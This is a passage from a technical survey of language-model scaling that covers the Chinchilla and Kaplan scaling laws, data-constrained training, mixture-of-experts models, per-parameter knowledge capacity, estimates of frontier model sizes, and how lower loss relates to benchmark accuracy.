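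| Parameters | Parameter term | Data term at 300 billion tokens | Loss at 300 billion tokens | Loss at 20 tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.357 | 0.132 | 2.306 | 2.530 |
| 10 billion | 0.160 | 0.132 | 2.110 | 2.131 |
| 100 billion | 0.072 | 0.132 | 2.021 | 1.955 |
| 1 trillion | 0.032 | 0.132 | 1.982 | 1.878 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.132 | 1.949 | 1.817 |

At 300 billion training tokens, the loss falls with every increase in model size, so premise 1 holds throughout. But the gains shrink: the first three tenfold increases in parameters lower the loss by 0.197, 0.088 and 0.040. However large the model, its loss never gets below 1.949. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens would do almost as well as an infinitely large one trained on 300 billion.

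### Splitting a compute budget

Since C ≈ 6 × N × D, a larger model gets fewer tokens from the same budget. Moving compute from tokens to parameters lowers the parameter term and raises the data term. The loss is lowest where the two effects cancel:

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

Because α and β are nearly equal, the best split makes the two terms about the same size. Solving for N gives

N ∝ C^(β/(α+β))

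With the corrected constants, the exponent is 0.51, so parameters and tokens should grow at almost the same rate, and the best ratio is around 20 tokens per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues had also estimated the exponent without the formula and got 0.49. For each of nine fixed compute budgets, they trained models of many sizes and found the size with the lowest loss, then measured how that size changed as the budget grew.

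Kaplan and colleagues had estimated that the optimal model size grows as compute raised to the power 0.73. With 1,000 times as much compute, that implies a model about 155 times as large, trained on about 6.5 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues' estimate implies increasing both about 32-fold.

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference between their results and the OpenAI team's to the learning rate schedule. The OpenAI team had used a schedule set for about 130 billion tokens in every run, and took the loss partway through as the result of a shorter run. The learning rate had not yet come down at that point, which makes short runs look worse than they would with a schedule matched to their length. Two studies from 2024 found that this was not the main reason for the difference.

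Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, point to the way Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI counted parameters, which left out the vocabulary table. The table hardly matters in a large model, but in one with 10 million other parameters it is about half the total. When Pearce and Song applied the DeepMind formula without the table, using only OpenAI's model sizes, they got an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78. They also trained five tiny models and got 0.49 with the table and 0.74 without it.

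Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced OpenAI's setup and then changed one thing at a time, using more than 900 training runs:

| Setup | Exponent |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's | 0.84 |
| Also count the compute of the output layer | 0.71 |
| Also shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.60 |
| Also match the learning rate decay to the length of the run | 0.57 |
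| Tune the optimizer for each size, with no decay at all | 0.50 |

(The series starts above 0.73 because OpenAI's published figure includes a later correction for batch size. The uncorrected figure was 0.88.)

The warm-up had a surprisingly large effect. OpenAI's warm-up lasted about 1.6 billion tokens at every model size, and the best stopping point for the smallest models came before it ended. Small models therefore seemed to need more tokens than they do, so the number of tokens needed appeared to grow more slowly with compute than it does. The BERT studies had a similar problem, where a setting that suited one size of model distorted the comparison with another.

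Pearce and Song think parameter counting accounts for much of the gap, while in Porian and colleagues' experiments the output layer accounts for a bit more than a third. Porian and colleagues have the stronger experimental evidence because they used models of up to 901 million parameters, compared with 4.6 million for Pearce and Song. Either way, the corrected exponent is about 0.5.

### Chinchilla against Gopher

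DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, or about one token per parameter. By the corrected formula, its limited data added 0.132 to the loss and its limited parameters only 0.050, so it was too large for its compute budget. Hoffmann and colleagues spent about the same compute on Chinchilla, which had a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the tokens.

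| | Chinchilla | Gopher |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 70 billion | 280 billion |
| Training tokens | 1.4 trillion | 300 billion |
| MMLU | 67.6% | 60.0% |
| RACE, middle school | 86.8% | 75.1% |
| RACE, high school | 82.3% | 71.6% |
| LAMBADA | 77.4% | 74.5% |

The smaller model scored higher in every row. Within MMLU, it did better in 51 of the 57 subjects, tied in two and did worse in four, including formal logic and college mathematics. The narrowest gap, on LAMBADA, is still more than three standard errors. Megatron-Turing NLG, which has 530 billion parameters, more than seven times as many as Chinchilla, and was trained on 270 billion tokens, scored 76.6% on LAMBADA, also less than Chinchilla.

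The comparison is imperfect because Chinchilla also had a slightly different tokenizer, a slightly different mix of text and a newer version of the Adam optimizer, which Hoffmann and colleagues found helpful on its own. The corrected formula predicts a loss for Chinchilla only 0.026 lower than Gopher's. Either that small difference produced gains of 7 points on MMLU and more than 10 on RACE, or the other changes contributed. The comparison also covers just one pair of models at this scale. But the result agrees with the 400 smaller runs, and it is a clear counterexample to the idea that the larger of two models must be more accurate. According to the formula, a model trained on Gopher's 300 billion tokens would have needed about 2 trillion parameters to match Chinchilla.

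### The 2019 models again

Shoeybi and colleagues trained three GPT-2-style models on 157 billion tokens each. That is about 440 tokens per parameter for the model with 355 million parameters, 63 for the one with 2.5 billion and 19 for the one with 8.3 billion. The largest was therefore almost exactly the right size for its compute, three years before anyone published the rule of about 20 tokens per parameter, and the smallest had trained far past the optimum. GPT-3 was trained on 1.7 tokens per parameter. For the same compute, the corrected formula gives an optimum of about 53 billion parameters and a trillion tokens.

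The formula can also fill in, roughly, the runs that NVIDIA didn't do:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Compute | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 355 million | 157 billion (NVIDIA's run) | 3.4 × 10²⁰ | 2.50 |
| 1.6 billion | 35 billion | 3.4 × 10²⁰ | 2.41 |
| 8.3 billion | 6.7 billion | 3.4 × 10²⁰ | 2.52 |
| 355 million | 3.7 trillion | 7.8 × 10²¹ | 2.38 |
| 8.3 billion | 157 billion (NVIDIA's run) | 7.8 × 10²¹ | 2.16 |

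The predicted loss falls by 0.34 from NVIDIA's smallest model, which has 355 million parameters, to its largest. Training the smallest model on more tokens, until it had used as much compute as the largest, would have lowered its loss by only a third as much. Even unlimited text would only have brought its loss down to 2.33. Most of the gain therefore depended on size, in the sense that the smallest model could not have achieved it.

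At the smaller budget, however, a 23-fold increase in size makes almost no difference, because the 355-million-parameter model is too small for that budget and the 8.3-billion one is far too large. A model of 1.6 billion parameters beats both. (The prediction of 2.52 is probably too low, since Besiroglu and colleagues had to leave out five runs with less than 0.4 tokens per parameter, whose loss was much higher than the formula allows.) So NVIDIA's series shows the effect of increasing size and compute together.

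The formula also helps to explain why the gains shrank. For the three steps from 355 million parameters to Microsoft's 17 billion, it predicts falls in loss of 0.09, 0.05 and 0.04 per doubling. The measured falls on WikiText-103 were 0.15, 0.10 and 0.06. The numbers aren't directly comparable, because the text and the tokenizer differ, but the pattern is similar. In the DeepMind formula, each doubling in size cuts the parameter term by about 21%, so successive doublings lower the loss by less. Because the parameter and data terms are added, this slowdown would occur with any amount of text.

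### Training small models past the optimum

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, stresses that 20 tokens per parameter is the best ratio only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. Developers also have to pay for running the model afterwards. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so the total compute over a model's life is roughly

6 × N × D + 2 × N × (tokens processed in use)

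By the corrected formula, a model with 35 billion parameters, half of Chinchilla's size, would need about 3.6 trillion training tokens, or 104 per parameter, to match Chinchilla's loss. Training it would take 30% more compute than training Chinchilla, but running it would take half as much compute per token. The smaller model would use less compute overall once it had processed about 2.5 trillion tokens in use, or 2.5 billion requests of 1,000 tokens each.

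Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, did this calculation with real-world costs as well as operation counts. They concluded that developers who expect around a billion requests should train smaller models for longer than the 20-to-1 rule suggests. They also trained 47 models and found that quality kept improving up to 10,000 tokens per parameter. But formulas fitted only at ordinary ratios overestimated how much the extra tokens helped at that extreme.

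A model with fewer than about 11 billion parameters could not match Chinchilla's loss with any amount of text, because its parameter term alone would exceed the sum of Chinchilla's two terms. Above that limit, models of many different sizes can reach the same loss, so parameter count is a poor guide to quality when comparing models from different developers or years.

### Depth and width

Models with the same N can have their parameters arranged differently, for example in fewer, wider layers, but Kaplan and colleagues found that this barely affects the loss. A model with 6 layers of width 4,288 came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 layers of width 1,600, the shape of the largest GPT-2. A 3% difference is small for such an extreme change in shape. By their power law, removing about a third of the parameters would have the same effect.

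Accuracy after fine-tuning can be more sensitive. Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2021), in *Scale Efficiently*, trained more than 200 versions of T5, a Google transformer with one stack of layers that reads the input and another that writes the output. T5's standard sizes above "Large" grow mainly by widening the inner parts of each layer, while each stack stays at 24 layers. Tay and colleagues compared them with deeper, narrower models on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests:

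| Model | Layers per stack | Parameters | Pretraining loss | SuperGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XL | 24 | 2.9 billion | 1.487 | 78.0 |
| Large, deepened | 36 | 1.1 billion | 1.564 | 79.3 |
| XXL | 24 | 11.3 billion | 1.430 | 79.2 |
| XL, deepened | 32 | 3.8 billion | 1.500 | 79.9 |

XL and a deeper version of it had nearly the same pretraining loss, but the deeper one scored almost two points higher after fine-tuning. The deepened Large model also scored higher than XL after fine-tuning, although it had only 38% of XL's parameters and a clearly worse pretraining loss.

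Some of these differences could be luck. On an average that also includes two other sets of tests, the deeper model scored 0.8 to 0.9 points higher at two of the standard sizes, but at the other three the two shapes scored within about 0.2 points of each other. Tay and colleagues still expect a very large model to beat a tiny one whatever its shape. They argue only that loss can mislead a developer choosing between models of similar size. Depth also has a practical drawback, because layers have to run one after another, while many chips can share the work of a wide layer.

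### When the text runs out

All the calculations so far assume fresh text, and developers may not have enough of it. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that training sets would match the total stock of public human-written text in 2026. Developers can train a model on the same text several times, but it eventually starts to memorise that text, and its loss on text it hasn't seen then rises.

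Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, measured this with hundreds of models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters and up to 16 passes. They added a penalty to the DeepMind formula, where U is the number of distinct tokens and R the number of passes:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(U × R)^β + P × (R − 1)^δ × (N/U^γ)^κ

The penalty is zero for a single pass. It grows with the number of passes and with the size of the model relative to the text, so larger models overfit sooner. The fitted δ is above 1, so each extra pass adds more to the penalty than the one before.

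How large the penalty is depends on weight decay, a setting that shrinks the weights slightly at every training step and so discourages memorising. Ten times the usual weight decay cut the coefficient P by about 70%. Lovelace and colleagues then used their formula to choose a model for each budget, with 250 million distinct tokens, and trained it:

| Compute | Usual weight decay | Perplexity | Strong weight decay | Perplexity |
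|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10¹⁸ | 350 million parameters, 6 passes | 23.38 | 350 million parameters, 6 passes | 22.93 |
| 5 × 10¹⁸ | 700 million, 5 passes | 22.91 | 550 million, 6 passes | 21.66 |
| 1 × 10¹⁹ | 3 billion, 2 passes | 23.13 | 1 billion, 6 passes | 20.34 |

Doubling the compute and quadrupling the model's size raised perplexity slightly with the usual weight decay, but with strong weight decay, perplexity kept falling as the models grew.

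Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, propose a more pessimistic formula, in which any fixed dataset has a best model size. Beyond that size, the lowest achievable loss rises even with unlimited compute. They saw this in small networks that classify images of handwritten digits, where the best size for 60,000 images was around 250,000 parameters. Their formula also predicted held-out runs better than its competitors in 16 of 18 tests. But they built the turning point into the formula, and each fit assumes one fixed training recipe. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, found that with suitable regularization (weight decay and similar measures against memorising), the loss on a fixed dataset fell steadily as a power law in the parameter count. The turning point may therefore come from the recipe, at least over the range of sizes researchers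 have tested.

Baron and colleagues went further and worked out how the recipe should change. They trained models of 30 to 398 million parameters on 25 to 400 million distinct tokens, and searched for the best learning rate and weight decay at 110 combinations of text, size and passes. The best weight decay was proportional to

N^0.40 × R^0.66 / U^0.87

A model ten times larger needs about 2.5 times the weight decay. The researchers also trained several models from different random seeds and averaged their predicted probabilities, a method called ensembling.

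On 100 million tokens, the older approach with fixed settings reached its best loss, 3.35, at 10¹⁹ operations and got worse with more compute. The new approach reached 3.27 with the same compute and just under 3.20 with ten times as much. That last run used 12 times the compute of the largest runs used to fit the formula, so it tested whether the formula extrapolates. The differences are too large to be luck, since the loss varied between seeds by only about 0.004 in one setup.

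In these experiments, it was the ensemble that kept improving. As the compute budget grew, the recommended size of each model and the number of passes levelled off, and the extra compute went into training more models. When Baron and colleagues tuned the settings but used a single model, the loss eventually rose again. Their measurements therefore show that the best total number of parameters keeps growing with compute for an ensemble, but they don't show this for a single model. Baron and colleagues warn against treating an ensemble as one big model, because making a model larger speeds up overfitting, while adding members to an ensemble usually reduces it.

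The much bolder claim comes from a blog post by Q Labs, a research company where several of them work. In *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them* (2026), Vegesna, Baron and colleagues apply the formula to 5 trillion tokens and 10²⁹ operations, about 170,000 times Chinchilla's compute. For that much text, the 20-to-1 rule would give a model of 250 billion parameters. The extrapolated formula gives about 7,000 times as many, or roughly 1.75 quadrillion across the whole ensemble. By the paper's rule of thumb, the ensemble would have only three or four models, so each would still need hundreds of trillions of parameters.

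That extrapolates to 12,500 times as much text as their largest dataset and a billion times as much compute as their largest test. Formulas that fit small runs well can disagree completely when extrapolated that far. If the model grows without limit on a fixed dataset, Lovelace and colleagues' formula predicts that a single pass still lowers the loss to a floor set by the amount of text, while Bryant and Liu's predicts that the loss rises back to that of a model that has learned nothing.

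## What the parameters themselves buy: stored knowledge and sparse models

In every model discussed so far except ALBERT, each weight is used in the calculation for every token, so a model with more parameters also does more arithmetic per token. GPT-3's gains on trivia questions could therefore come from more room to store facts or from more computation on each question. ALBERT shares its weights, so it does a lot of arithmetic with few parameters. Many leading models are now mixtures of experts, which do the opposite by storing far more weights than they use on any one token.

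Experiments with these models suggest that factual recall depends mainly on the total number of parameters, while accuracy on multi-step problems depends more on the computation per token and the amount of training text, though this division is only approximate.

### How a mixture of experts works

An ordinary transformer, called dense, has one feed-forward network in each layer, and every token passes through it. A mixture-of-experts layer has many feed-forward networks, the experts, and a small router that picks a few of them for each token:

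1. The router multiplies the token's vector x by a learned matrix, which gives a score sᵢ for each expert.
2. It keeps the k experts with the highest scores and converts those scores into shares that add up to 1: gᵢ = e^(sᵢ) / (sum of e^(sⱼ) over the chosen experts).
3. Each chosen expert transforms the vector, and the layer outputs the weighted sum: y = sum of gᵢ × Expertᵢ(x).

The model doesn't run the remaining experts for that token. Developers train the router's matrix along with the other weights and add a penalty to the training loss so that the router doesn't send most tokens to the same few experts.

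The total parameter count includes all the experts, while the active count includes only the weights used on one token. Training compute depends on the active count:

C ≈ 6 × N_active × D

Adding experts without changing k, the number used for each token, increases the total parameter count but barely changes the computation per token. Raising k increases that computation without adding parameters.

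The technical report Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* describes a model of this kind in unusual detail. It has 78 layers, half with an ordinary feed-forward network and half with 512 experts, of which the router picks 8. The published dimensions imply about 47 million weights per expert, which gives the following breakdown:

| | Total | Active per token |
|---|---|---|
| Experts in 39 layers | 942 billion | 14.7 billion |
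| Attention, ordinary feed-forward networks and everything else | 20 billion | 20 billion |
| Whole model | 962 billion | 34.7 billion |

Each token uses 3.6% of the weights. By the formula above, the main pretraining run of 30 trillion tokens took about 6.2 × 10²⁴ operations. A dense model with 962 billion parameters would have needed 28 times as many.

The saving is only in arithmetic. The hardware still has to store all 962 billion weights and send tokens between chips that hold different experts. This is one reason to measure training time as well as arithmetic. Microsoft AI found that its alternating layout matched the quality of a layout with experts in every layer, using 94% of the arithmetic but only 73% of the training time.

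### How many bits a parameter can store

To measure how much a model stores, researchers need facts that it can't work out from other facts. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented people with randomly chosen birth dates, birth cities, universities, degree subjects and employers. Recording one person's details takes about 48 bits, plus a few more for the name. They turned the details into short English biographies, trained GPT-2-style models of many sizes on them, and calculated how much information the weights must contain to account for the models' accuracy.

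The models stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, at any depth or width, if each fact had appeared 1,000 times in training. At that rate, a model with 100 million parameters could learn the details of nearly 4 million people. With 100 exposures per fact, capacity fell to 1 bit per parameter. Rounding the trained weights to 8 bits each did not reduce capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

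Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used random strings instead of facts. Each string had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. A model that assigns high probability to the right tokens can be used to compress the string, and the researchers counted the bits it saves:

bits memorized = bits in the data − sum of log₂(1 / probability given to each token)

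Models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters stored more information as the dataset grew, until the total levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

The two figures differ partly because the models had different things to learn. The models trained on random strings only had to memorise them. The wording and sentence order of the biographies changed from one exposure to the next, so those models also had to learn English sentences and recognise the same fact in different forms. Allen-Zhu and Li wanted knowledge that a model can use to answer a question, which takes more than continuing a familiar string.

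Training length probably matters too. A dataset just large enough to fill the largest model of Morris and colleagues would have had about 100,000 strings, and the model would have seen each one about 20,000 times. Numerical precision explains little of the gap, since doubling it from 16 to 32 bits raised capacity only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits per weight. Neither study measured both quantities on the same models, so we can't say how much each difference contributes.

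A third experiment, in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), used the method of Morris and colleagues on random labels and found a capacity of 0.78 bits per parameter. The number of bits per parameter depends on the setup, but in all three studies capacity was roughly proportional to the parameter count.

Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters could store everything in the English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks. Real models of that size store much less. The experiments suggest this is because web text repeats most facts far fewer than 1,000 times and surrounds them with text that isn't worth remembering. When seven eighths of the training tokens were junk, capacity for facts seen 100 times fell by a factor of 20. Marking the useful passages, much as a web address such as wikipedia.org would, reduced the loss to a factor of 2. If each parameter stores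 so little under realistic conditions, a larger model will store more facts, even though a smaller one could in principle store them all.

Allen-Zhu and Li also tested a mixture-of-experts model with 32 experts. It used 8.8% of its parameters on each token, but its capacity per total parameter was only 1.3 times lower than a dense model's. So weights that are unused on most tokens still store facts almost as well as weights that are always used.

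### More experts: better recall, mixed results on reasoning

*Mixture of Parrots* (Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues, 2024) compared the two abilities directly, using small models and artificial tasks. One task was to memorize a phone book of made-up names and eight-digit numbers. The largest book a model could learn with 90% accuracy depended on its total parameters, and a sparse model with 42 million active parameters beat a dense one ten times that size. The other task was to find the shortest path between two points in an unfamiliar network of 50 points. Extra experts helped little, and accuracy depended mainly on the number of active parameters.

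They also proved a result that helps explain the difference. In a one-layer transformer, attention first compresses the information about the network into a single vector, which is the only input the experts receive. If the vector is too short to carry the necessary information, no number of experts can recover it. Spreading a fixed number of parameters over K experts makes the vector shorter by a factor of √K, so with enough experts a sparse model can't solve a path problem that a dense model of the same total size can. Memorizing n arbitrary labels, by contrast, takes around n parameters in a dense model, while a sparse model of width m can do it with about √(n × m) active ones. Because the proof covers only one layer, it doesn't set a limit on real models, which have dozens of layers that can each add a step to the calculation.

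Jelassi and colleagues then trained language models on about 63 billion tokens of ordinary text or mathematics. With the same total number of parameters, sparse models matched dense ones on trivia but did worse on commonsense and maths questions. That comparison favours the dense models, which do far more arithmetic per token. Among models with equal perplexity, the sparse ones were better at trivia and about as good at reasoning.

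A developer with a fixed budget cares more about the comparison at equal training compute. Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Parameters vs FLOPs*, made it at several budgets, using sparsity S, the share of experts that stay inactive. The loss fell as sparsity rose. The best total parameter count went up while the best active count went down, which left compute for more training tokens. To describe this, they added two terms to the DeepMind formula for the loss:

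L = a/N^α + b/D^β + c/(1 − S)^λ + d/((1 − S)^δ × N^γ) + e

where N is the total parameter count. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) fitted the same kind of formula to new training runs and found the same three trends at all five of its compute budgets. Premise 1 therefore holds for total parameters as well, provided that developers can afford the memory.

Abnar and colleagues found that sparser models did as well as denser ones with the same loss on most tests, but worse on reading comprehension, where the answer is in the passage and the model doesn't need to have stored it. They suspect that the sparser models do too little arithmetic per token. Consistent with this, writing out their reasoning helped sparse models more than dense ones with a similar number of active parameters.

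Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, found that adding experts can reduce accuracy on some tasks. They trained models with 8 to 256 experts per layer, 2 to 16 of them active, each on 125 billion tokens. As they added experts, accuracy on TriviaQA kept rising, but accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, rose and then fell, even though the pretraining loss kept improving. The best results came at around 20 training tokens per total parameter, and models with more active experts did better at the same ratio. A separate series trained mostly on code showed the same pattern on two programming tests.

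Reinforcement learning on maths problems and taking the most common of 128 answers both raised scores generally, but models with too many experts still scored lower than those with fewer.

Nakamura and colleagues think that adding experts hurts reasoning because the same text is divided among more of them, so each one learns from fewer tokens. Recall still improves because the model can store more. If they are right, the drop in GSM8K accuracy comes from a shortage of training text, and they acknowledge that a larger training set might favour sparser models for reasoning too.

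The link between parameters and knowledge also appears in models without experts. Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025), in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, trained models with 40 million to 8 billion parameters at nine compute budgets. For a given budget, the best model for factual questions was larger and trained on fewer tokens than the model with the lowest overall loss, while the best model for code was smaller and trained on more. The training text was 58% knowledge-rich documents and 20% code, which could have caused this difference, so the team varied those shares at the smallest budget. Even with equal shares, the best model for factual questions was larger than the best model for code.

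### Obscure facts as a measure of size

Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested models that people actually use on about 1,300 questions, such as the founding year of a little-known museum or the research field of a computer scientist with few citations. Across 93 open-weight models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rose by about 16 points for each tenfold increase in size. Among the 41 mixture-of-experts models, total parameters explained 67% of the variation in accuracy, while active parameters explained 41%.

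Newer models did not know significantly more than older ones of the same size. The estimated gain over almost three years was 0.13 points a month, but the true gain could be zero. Small models have improved much faster on reasoning tests, so better training methods seem to have improved reasoning more than the number of facts a parameter can hold.

Li's choice of questions probably makes the relationship look tighter than it is. Li graded their difficulty with six models arranged from small to large, and dropped the roughly 15% of questions that a smaller model got right and a larger one got wrong. This removed evidence against a link with size. Li also ranked the open models among the six by total parameters, which may have favoured the total over the active count. The phone-book experiment doesn't have this problem, and it supports the same conclusion.

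### The sizes of leading models

Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, traced the growth from 117 million parameters in GPT-1 to 175 billion in GPT-3 and an estimated 1.8 trillion in GPT-4, whose size OpenAI did not publish. Erdil, then at the research group Epoch AI, argued that leading models had shrunk about tenfold since GPT-4's release in March 2023, and estimated that GPT-4o had around 200 billion parameters and Claude 3.5 Sonnet around 400 billion.

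These are also estimates, based on price and speed. GPT-4o produced 100 to 150 tokens a second and cost $10 per million tokens, while GPT-4 cost $60 per million. Erdil warned that the GPT-4o estimate could be off by a factor of two.

The explanation for the shrinking models was mostly economic. Demand had grown so fast that running a model cost more than developers had planned, and models that reason at length produce many more tokens per answer. Developers had also learned to train smaller models on more text and to have them imitate larger ones. Erdil didn't expect the shrinkage to last, and gave an 80% chance that most next-generation models would have more parameters than GPT-4.

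The growth of open-weight models is easier to follow because developers publish the models' sizes. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) gives the parameter counts for R1, and *Kimi K2* (2025) gives them for K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi (2026) announced a later Moonshot model, K3, as the first open model to reach 2.8 trillion parameters. K3 activates 16 of its 896 experts, and Kimi's model card gives the number of active parameters.

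| Model | Year | Total parameters | Active parameters | Share active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | 175 billion | 100% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 2025 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 3.2% |
| MAI-Thinking-1 | 2026 | 962 billion | 34.7 billion | 3.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% |

Kimi K3 has 16 times as many parameters as GPT-3 but uses about 40% fewer on each token. Models with about a trillion parameters are no longer exceptional, and Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* (2026) calls its model "medium-sized".

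Li used accuracy on the factual test to estimate the size of closed models. The estimates are 4.7 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5 (90% range 1.5 to 15.1 trillion) and 3.5 trillion for Claude Fable 5 (1.1 to 11.2 trillion). The estimate for GPT-5 is 2 trillion, but its range of 0.6 to 6.3 trillion is too wide to tell whether it is larger than GPT-4.

The method can also count a model's refusals to answer as missing knowledge. It puts Claude Opus 4.6 at 1.3 trillion parameters and Opus 4.8 at 236 billion, mainly because the later model more often declines to answer. Li's accuracy scores suggest about 620 billion parameters for GPT-4 and about 390 billion for GPT-4o, a much smaller drop than Erdil described, although both ranges are wide enough to include Erdil's figures.

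### Does reasoning depend only on computation?

Tang Jie, founder of the Chinese developer Zhipu, argued in August 2026 that the industry pays too much attention to parameter counts. According to a summary of his argument in the news site TMTPost's *从数参数到算算力* ("From counting parameters to counting computing power"), which the site labels as AI-generated, total parameters are like a warehouse that limits how much a model can know, while active parameters and depth determine how far it can carry a chain of reasoning. A model may remember many known security flaws, but to exploit a new one it may have to work through twenty steps without losing track.

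Tang's main evidence is a comparison of two Zhipu models. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, with 753 billion total and 40 billion active parameters, but had another month of training after pretraining, including reinforcement learning. Its score on an index of benchmarks rose from 53 to 60. So a model can improve substantially without more parameters. But because both models are the same size, the comparison can't show whether a larger base would have improved as well, and Tang has not ruled out enlarging it.

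TMTPost also cites Google's Switch Transformer, an early mixture of experts. It reports that, compared with a dense model that did the same amount of arithmetic, the sparse model scored 6.2 points higher on trivia, 6.7 points higher on Winogrande, and 2.7 points lower on ARC Challenge, a set of hard science questions. TMTPost concludes that extra parameters help a model remember more, not think more deeply. But Jelassi and colleagues count Winogrande as a reasoning test, and the sparse model gained more there than on trivia.

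People who credit computation don't always mean the same thing. In its keynote *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026), Microsoft AI said that "intelligence is now a function of compute", referring to training compute. Training a larger base model is one way to use that compute, so this doesn't conflict with the view that larger base models reason better. Tang makes a narrower claim about the arithmetic a model does on each token and the training it receives after pretraining.

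Erdil argues for larger base models. If two models of different sizes get the same budget for answering a question, Erdil expects the larger one to gain more as the budget grows, because the smaller one may lose track of a long text or miss the more complex patterns that hard problems require. Erdil gives no measurements to support this prediction. The sharp rise in two-digit addition accuracy among the largest GPT-3 models is consistent with it, but also with Tang's view, because those models are dense.

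Comparisons between released models don't settle the matter. From Kimi K2 to K3, total parameters grew 2.8-fold and active parameters 3.3-fold, but the architecture and training data changed too. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes an open model with 375 billion total parameters and 23 billion active ones. Compared with four other open-weight models, three of which activate 40 to 55 billion parameters, it came first on two benchmarks and second on eight. It led on one test of multi-step work with software tools, although ranking the models by active parameters would have put it near the bottom.

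A better test would hold active parameters and training text fixed, add experts, and give every model the same further training. Nakamura and colleagues did this, but with 125 billion tokens, while MAI-Thinking-1 trained on 30 trillion. If their best ratio of 20 tokens per total parameter held at that scale, extra experts would start to hurt reasoning at about 1.5 trillion total parameters. For Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, which trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, the limit would be about 775 billion, less than the trillion parameters it has.

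## Does lower perplexity bring higher accuracy?

As Nakamura and colleagues added experts to their sparse models, loss kept falling, but accuracy on school maths problems rose and then fell. This is an exception to premise 2, that lower loss brings higher accuracy on tasks other than the pretraining one. Loss and accuracy usually improve together, especially among models trained on the same text with the same recipe. But loss is an average over every token of a text, while a test score often depends on only a few tokens, so equal falls in loss can change a score by very different amounts.

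### When every token has to be right

Suppose the answer to a question is ten tokens long and a test gives credit only if all ten are correct. If the model picks each token at random according to its probabilities, its chance of producing the whole answer is the product of ten probabilities. In terms of the average loss on those tokens, that is

P(all ten right) = e^(−10 × loss)

| Loss per token | Chance of getting one token right | Average number of wrong tokens | Exact matches |
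|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | 3.9 | 0.7% |
| 0.3 | 74% | 2.6 | 5% |
| 0.2 | 82% | 1.8 | 14% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 0.01 | 99% | 0.1 | 90% |

Cutting the loss from 0.5 to 0.3 adds about 4 points to the exact-match score, while cutting it from 0.3 to 0.1 adds 32. The number of wrong tokens falls much more evenly. The model's predictions improve all along, but somebody who looked only at exact matches might conclude that it had suddenly learned the task.

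The formula assumes that all questions are equally hard. If the loss is zero on half of them and 0.6 per token on the other half, the average is still 0.3, but the model gets 50% of the answers right instead of 5%. So the average loss doesn't determine accuracy, even when we measure the loss on the test's own answers.

Accuracy also depends on how the model picks its tokens. If every correct token had a probability of 74%, a model that always picks the most probable token would get every answer in the 0.3 row right, because no other token could be more probable. Such a model's score depends on how often the correct token is the most probable one, and a small change in probability can change which token that is.

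### When the wrong options matter too

Multiple-choice tests add a complication. Researchers usually calculate the probability that a model gives to each option and count the most probable one as its answer. Whether the model is right then depends on the gap between the correct option and its strongest rival. Here are three imaginary models answering the same four-option question:

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
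|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right option | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Probability of the strongest wrong option | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Probability of each of the other two | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Loss on the right option | 3.91 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| Right option's share of the four | 29% | 38% | 45% |
| Result | Wrong | Wrong | Right |

(The probabilities don't add up to 1 because the model could also continue with something that isn't an option.)

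The probability of the right answer rises fivefold from A to B, but the result is still wrong. The result becomes right at C, even though that probability is the same as at B.

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) examines this calculation in five families of models and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, the researchers measured how closely the result of each scoring step tracked training compute. The log probability of the right answer tracked compute well. The relationship was weaker for the ordinary probability, weaker again once they divided that probability by the total for the listed options, and weakest for accuracy.

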